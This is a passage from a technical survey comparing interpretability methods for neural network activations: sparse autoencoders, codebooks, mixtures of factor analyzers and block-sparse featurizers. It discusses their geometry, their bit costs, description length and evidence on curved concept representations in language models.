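Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested the objection on synthetic data. They defined 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved or multi-dimensional shapes such as circles and spheres, and added up four at a time. This allows about 10.7 million combinations, far too many for a separate region each. They then measured how much of the variance in each concept's contribution a method could recover with a single unit. (For the SAE, they allowed as many features as the concept has dimensions.)

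| Method | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| MFA | 0.38 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, with the subspaces of several regions added together | 0.88 |
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 |

Fel and colleagues propose block-sparse featurizers as an alternative. These resemble SAEs, but their directions are grouped into blocks that turn on together, and only the k blocks with the largest contributions are active. A block can therefore represent a multi-dimensional concept, and the contributions of several blocks can be added together. Like MFA loadings, the directions within a block can be rotated freely. To get well-defined axes, the researchers collect a block's contributions and sort the directions by how much the contributions vary along them. The same method would work for an MFA region.

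The third row suggests that the MFA learned useful subspaces but failed because it could not add them. But the researchers built the data as sums, which they describe as a hypothesis about real networks, so the test shows what happens if that hypothesis is true. The scores also depend on the setup. In a similar synthetic test, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports 0.77 for a block-sparse featurizer, 0.36 for single SAE features, and up to 0.65 for grouped SAE features.

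Fel and colleagues worked with vision models. A comparison on language-model activations would be more relevant to the claims of Shafran and colleagues. On those activations, an MFA sometimes reconstructs as well as an SAE.

### How common are multi-dimensional concepts?

The evidence that language models represent concepts as curved shapes is good for concepts with an obvious order. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, filled sentence templates with different days, colors, temperatures and years and examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Days formed a loop, while colors formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from the centroid for Wednesday to that for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

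*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) adds that, for weekdays and months in the same model, distances between activations approximately match distances between the model's output probabilities. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) found circles, lines and clusters for different concepts of time, and these shapes were stable across model families and sizes.

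SAEs also break such shapes into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found that the features covered overlapping parts of each curve, and that reconstructing a curve took many more features than it has dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature curve. An MFA similarly divides a curve into regions, but each region also has directions to move along.

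*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model decides where to break a line, found that discrete features and a continuous curve can be equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism. The features helped the researchers discover the mechanism but complicated the explanation by splitting it into many small parts.

All these studies started from concepts with a known order, such as dates or quantities, so they can't show how common curved concepts are. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds that purely linear descriptions are often inadequate, but it states that its evidence is limited to numerical settings and that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

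Broader searches have found mostly low-dimensional structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined one layer of Qwen 3.5 without choosing concepts in advance. Most of the units it found had very few dimensions, and a minority had more complicated shapes. In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, and the average block effectively used between two and four. Ten loadings per region may therefore be more than are needed to represent most single concepts, though a region that contains several concepts could use all ten.

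## How the methods compare in geometry, bits and error

Researchers have mostly tested codebooks, SAEs and mixtures of factor analyzers on different tasks, so the published scores are rarely comparable. One can still compare how the methods divide up the space of activations and how many bits they need to describe one activation, since neither comparison depends on a task.

### Cells with one formula each

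Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs geometrically in *SplInterp*. All activations that turn on the same features form a cell. Within a cell, the SAE is affine, which means it multiplies every activation by the same matrix and adds the same constant. An activation belongs to a cell if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, such as "feature 1 scores higher than feature 3". The cells are therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a cell never leaves it.

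With k = 1, the four-feature SAE from the section on continuous strengths maps every activation (x, y) for which feature 1 scores highest to (x, 0), and every one for which feature 2 scores highest to (0, y). With k = 2, it reconstructs activations in the cell of features 1 and 2 exactly. K-means would return the same point for every activation in a cell.

Budd and colleagues therefore describe SAEs as a generalization of k-means. The output can vary within a cell, and there can be far more cells than dictionary entries. Four features with k = 2 allow up to six cells, and 65,536 features with k = 50 allow about 10¹⁷⁶. The output can also jump at the border between cells. With k = 1, the activation (2.01, 2) becomes (2.01, 0), while its neighbor (2, 2.01) becomes (0, 2.01). ReLU SAEs have no such jumps.

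### Power diagrams

The cells of a TopK SAE form a power diagram. In two dimensions, a power diagram divides the plane among a set of circles. The "power" of a point with respect to a circle is its squared distance from the center minus the squared radius, and each point belongs to the circle for which its power is lowest. If all the circles are the same size, each point belongs to the nearest center and the borders run halfway between centers, which makes the diagram a Voronoi diagram. Enlarging one circle moves the borders of its cell outward but keeps them straight. For example, if two circles have radii 3 and 1 and their centers are 4 apart, the border crosses the line between the centers at a distance of 3 from the first center and 1 from the second, where both powers are zero.

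To see why this describes an SAE, let wᵢ be the encoder's vector for feature i and bᵢ its offset. Put a center at wᵢ and use 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖² as the squared radius. (The definition allows negative values too.) Then the power of an activation a is

‖a − wᵢ‖² − (2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²) = ‖a‖² − 2(wᵢ · a + bᵢ).

The last bracket is the feature's score, and ‖a‖² is the same for all features, so the feature with the highest score has the lowest power. When k is greater than 1, each set of k features has its own cell. Budd and colleagues prove that these cells also form a power diagram, with each center at the average of k encoder vectors. Not every power diagram can arise this way. For example, no four points in a plane have the corners of a regular hexagon as their pairwise averages, so four features with k = 2 can't produce a diagram with those centers.

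When all the radii are zero, so that bᵢ = −‖wᵢ‖²/2, the code with the highest score is the nearest one. For the activation (3, 1) and the codes (2, 2), (6, 2) and (−1, 0), the scores are then 4, 0 and −3.5, and the powers are 2, 10 and 17, the same as the squared distances in the first section's table. An on-or-off SAE with k = 1 and these offsets would thus be an ordinary codebook, as long as the highest score is positive. Codebook features compare only directions, so their cells are cones that start at the origin.

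| Method | Cells | Output within a cell |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, nearest-code quantization | Voronoi diagram | One fixed vector |
| Codebook features | Cones | One fixed vector, the sum of k codes |
| On-or-off TopK SAE | Power diagram | One fixed vector, the sum of k directions |
| Continuous TopK SAE | Power diagram | Varies along k directions that other cells share |
| Mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) | Overlapping regions with curved borders | Varies along the region's own directions |

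Only the encoder determines an SAE's cells. For a given encoder, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Budd and colleagues used this to train SAEs by alternately updating the encoder and decoder. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method beat standard training for ReLU SAEs, especially with little data, but it was unstable for TopK SAEs with small k.

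### The most accurate scheme and its cost

Budd and colleagues also asked how accurate a scheme could be if every cell had its own affine formula. They charged a price λ for each coordinate used. The best scheme describes each cell by its mean m and its principal components, the directions u₁, u₂ and so on in which its activations vary most:

â = m + Σ (uⱼ · (a − m)) uⱼ.

It keeps only the components whose variance exceeds λ. If λ is 1 and a cell's components have variances of 9, 2 and 0.1, it uses two coordinates for that cell. It may use five for another cell, or none.

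This closely resembles an MFA. In the previous section's example, region A had its centroid at (6, 2) and varied horizontally. K-means would replace the activation (3, 1) with (6, 2), for a squared error of 10. Adding the local component moves the result to (3, 2), which reduces the error to 1. The MFA gave (3.3, 2), with an error of 1.09, because it treats a small part of the deviation as noise. Shafran and colleagues also gave every region ten directions for simplicity, whereas the optimal scheme would adapt the number to the region.

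As expected, in a small demonstration with 100 points in three clusters, the TopK SAE had a lower error than k-means and a higher error than k-means with one local component per cluster.

The tradeoff for this accuracy is that a coordinate has no shared meaning across regions. In the MFAs of Shafran and colleagues, one direction in the region for film genres leads toward fantasy, while one in the region for "National" leads toward sports leagues. If both are coordinate 1, a reader can't interpret a value of 2 for coordinate 1 without knowing the region. An SAE feature has the same direction in every region, so a reader can collect examples from all of them and describe the feature once.

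The comparison also ignores how much storage all these directions need. No one could store separate components for 10¹⁷⁶ cells, but the SAE covers them with 65,536 shared directions. Budd and colleagues acknowledge that they set this sharing aside. In practice, a scheme with local components can have only a tiny fraction of an SAE's cells, so we can't use the theorem to predict which will reconstruct better. The mixed results of Shafran and colleagues are consistent with this, since their largest MFAs beat the SAEs on two of four layers.

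### Very small SAEs as a clustering method

SAEs also become more like clustering when the dictionary is tiny. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 5 to 50 features and describe this as subspace clustering. They wanted to list the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning, assuming that a sentence involves one to three kinds of step. With 15 features and three active at a time, there are only 455 possible cells.

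A language model named the categories and scored each set for consistency, completeness and overlap. Across nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the gains leveled off at around 10 to 20 categories. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label.

The small dictionaries were also much more stable than large ones. Over five random seeds, an average of 93.3 percent of their features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found about 30 percent for a large SAE, though their stricter matching rule may account for some of the difference. But a list of 15 categories is far too coarse to describe everything in an activation. Venhoff and colleagues trained separate steering vectors for each category rather than using the SAE's directions, because directions that explain variance need not affect what a model does.

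### Channel capacity

A bottleneck that can send N different messages passes at most log₂ N bits, its channel capacity. For a codebook with C codes, k of them active,

N = C × (C − 1) × … × (C − k + 1) / k!.

There are C options for the first code, C − 1 for the second, and so on. Dividing by k! counts each set of codes only once, since their order doesn't change their sum. Choosing k = 2 codes from three gives three possible pairs, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

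Tamkin and colleagues calculated the capacity of a codebook with 10,000 codes, rounded up to whole bits, and compared it with ordinary activations.

| What passes through | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 coordinates at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 coordinates at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

With eight codes for each of its 16 heads, an attention layer in their largest model can pass at most 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about one-eleventh of the full activation at 16 bits per value. With 64 codes per head, the limit is about 8,900 bits, more than twice the size of the activation at 4 bits per value. Raising the limit sixfold improved next-token accuracy by less than two percentage points.

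A codebook carries less information than its capacity when it uses its codes unequally. In the model trained on the artificial TokFSM data, the first MLP layer used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, which can carry at most 3.5 bits. In one of the TinyStories models, a few codes were active very often and many almost never, much like words in a language. The average information in a single code is the entropy H from the section on VQ-VAEs.

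We can count bits the same way for SAEs and MFAs if we assume a precision for their continuous numbers. The next table uses 8 bits per number and a list of 32,768 entries.

| Description of one activation | Bits for the selection | Bits for the numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| MFA, one region and ten coordinates | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| 32 on-or-off features | 362 | 0 | 362 |
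| 32 features with strengths | 362 | 256 | 618 |

The strengths account for 41 percent of the SAE's bits. With the same 618 bits, an on-or-off dictionary could turn on 59 features instead of 32. Quirke and colleagues compared on-or-off and continuous dictionaries at equal k, which gave the continuous ones more information, so the on-or-off dictionaries' larger reconstruction errors are partly to be expected. A comparison at equal bits would show whether it is better to use those bits on strengths or on more active features. Coarser strengths might be a good compromise, since Cho and colleagues got most of the improvement in reconstruction by going from two levels to four.

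The MFA's very low total applies when one region accounts for the activation, but the method can blend several. The total also excludes the dictionary. With ten directions per region, 32,768 regions require about 360,000 stored vectors, 11 times as many as the SAE requires.

Some schemes also use their bits better than others. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* compares codebooks for whole vectors, separate codebooks for pieces of a vector, and rounding of single coordinates. More bits reduced the error for all three. In a controlled test on images, the best codebook for whole vectors had an image error (rFID) of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for pieces and 1.07 for rounding. Several of the less accurate schemes used all of their codes, and reconstruction error predicted image quality much better than codebook use did.

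### Choosing a dictionary by its total bits

Researchers often choose SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. At the extreme, this method favors an enormous dictionary with one entry per activation. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose counting bits instead, following the minimum description length principle. Among SAEs whose error stays below a chosen limit, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits to send the activations to someone who already has the decoder.

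A simple upper bound on the message for one activation is

L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, D the size of the dictionary and B the bits per strength. (This counts every order of the features separately. It gives 736 bits for the SAE in the table above, instead of 618.) For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 features active and B = 7, the bound is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376.

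At the other extreme, they consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it is seven times the 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, needed to name one such text. Adding the seven bits for the strength, as the formula does, gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it explains only 93 percent of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing. A better argument against the giant dictionary is its size, which the calculation treats as fixed and leaves out.

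Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error, reduced the precision of the strengths as far as the error allowed, and computed the entropy of each feature's strengths. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits, close to memorized examples. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result rests on looking at sample features from one simple dataset, and nobody scored how readable the features were.

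### When fewer active features take more bits

A dictionary can represent two concepts, A and B, with one feature each, or with three features that are never on together: "only A", "only B" and "both". Using three features always lowers the average number of active features, so it scores better on sparsity, but it scores better on description length only when A and B are closely related.

| Presence of A and B | Active, two features | Active, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
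|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (together 25% of the time) | 1 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.43 |
| Closely related (together 45% of the time) | 1 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 1.57 |

Both dictionaries describe the same four situations, so an ideal compression program would need the same number of bits for each. The totals differ because the researchers sum the entropies of the individual features. They do this deliberately, because they require an interpretable dictionary to have "independent additivity", which means that a reader can understand each feature without looking at the others. The total is therefore closer to the effort of reading the features one by one than to the true information content.

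Features can also be arranged in trees, in which a specific feature such as "bird" can be active only if a general one such as "animal" is. This saves bits because the code can leave out "bird" whenever "animal" is inactive. An MFA fits this pattern if we treat a region as the parent and its coordinates as the children. A reader would then have to understand each region together with its directions, but could do so separately from other regions.

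Mencattini and colleagues, whose theory of mixed features came up in the section on on-or-off SAEs, measure cost by the number of active features. For dictionaries with one concept per feature and concepts at right angles, they derive a simple law:

error + average number of active features = average number of concepts present.

In the earlier example with the concepts u and v, the right-hand side is 1.5. The dictionary that mixes them reaches a total of only 1.25, so it breaks the law and scores better on sparsity. It has no advantage in entropy, however, since both dictionaries take 1.62 bits, and the one with separate features makes no errors. Description length can therefore remove an incentive to mix concepts that sparsity creates, but only up to a point, because closely related concepts still end up sharing a feature.

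### Later uses of description length

Fel and colleagues apply the idea to block-sparse featurizers, in which groups of directions turn on together. They count the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the blocks' coordinates, the correction that brings the error down to a fixed level, and a share of the dictionary. Including the correction makes it fair to compare schemes with different errors.

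The error level was set by making activations of the vision model DINOv3 progressively coarser and measuring how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Accuracy at recognizing and outlining objects hardly fell until less than 80 percent of the variance was left. Depth estimation needed about 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

At the 80 percent level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions were best. The saving comes mainly from using fewer bits to specify which directions are selected. Specifying 32 of 32,768 directions takes 362 bits, but if the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, specifying 8 blocks takes 89 bits. Larger blocks have more coordinates to send, which eventually outweighs this saving. It is unclear whether the best block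 size would be the same for language models.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) uses entropy to estimate how many features a layer holds. It treats each SAE feature's share of the total activation strength over a dataset as a probability, and computes the perplexity of these shares, as one would for a codebook. Dividing the perplexity by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. If four features have equal shares in a layer with two neurons, the result is 2. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true values. In the language model Pythia 70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers. The measure can't distinguish features that occur one at a time from features that are all active together, because it adds up the strengths over the whole dataset before computing the shares.

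*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the bit count to measure how concise an explanation is. But the count covers the features' strengths, not the words that describe them. Two dictionaries can therefore need the same number of bits even if each feature takes a word to describe in one and a paragraph in the other.

### The methods side by side

The table summarizes the main methods. The last column gives the largest model on which researchers tried each one for interpretability.

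| Method | Unit | Number active | Model | Main loss | Main gain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE codebooks | Code | 1 per position | Codebook built in | Many codes unused or without clear meaning | Codes are easy to count | DALL-E mini |
| Quantized recurrent policies | State | 1 | Changed | Score roughly halved in Breakout | A transition table that software can check | Atari players |
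| Transformer Programs | Variable with a fixed set of values | 1 value per variable | Trained under restrictions | Over 50 points of accuracy on the hardest longer task | Code that anyone can run | Small single-task transformers |
| Codebook features | Code | 8 per attention head in the main model | Retrained | 3.8 points of next-token accuracy | Swapping codes changes the output | 410M |
| SAEs | Direction with a strength | 10–150 in public collections | Frozen | 13–34% of the variance outside the main direction | Candidate concepts without labels | GPT-4 (35B in public collections) |
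| On-or-off SAEs and transcoders | Direction | 16–128, or not fixed | Frozen | Larger errors, some features on very often | Often higher scores for rare features | 3B |
| Clusters and codebooks (LACOAT, VQLC, CLVQ-VAE) | Group of activations | 1 | Frozen | Position within the group | A short explanation of a classifier's prediction | 7B |
| MFAs | Region with local directions | Usually 1 region, 10 coordinates | Frozen | Shared meaning across regions, sums of concepts | Lower error than k-means, better steering than SAEs in most tests | 8B |

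The entries under "main loss" are not comparable across rows. Some are points of accuracy, one is a game score, one is a share of variance, and others have no number. The 3.8 points for codebook features also come from a network that adapted to its codebooks, while the SAE figures come from frozen models.

The gains are also hard to rank, because researchers compared codebook features with single neurons, CLVQ-VAE with hierarchical clustering, and MFAs with SAEs. Bits are a better basis for comparison than the number of active units, which means little without the size of the list and the number of lists per layer. A large model in the last column shows only that someone has run the method at that scale.

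Researchers have directly compared on-or-off dictionaries with continuous ones on SmolLM2 and Llama 3.2, and MFAs with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have fitted a codebook, an SAE and an MFA to the same activations with the same number of bits and then substituted each reconstruction into the running model.
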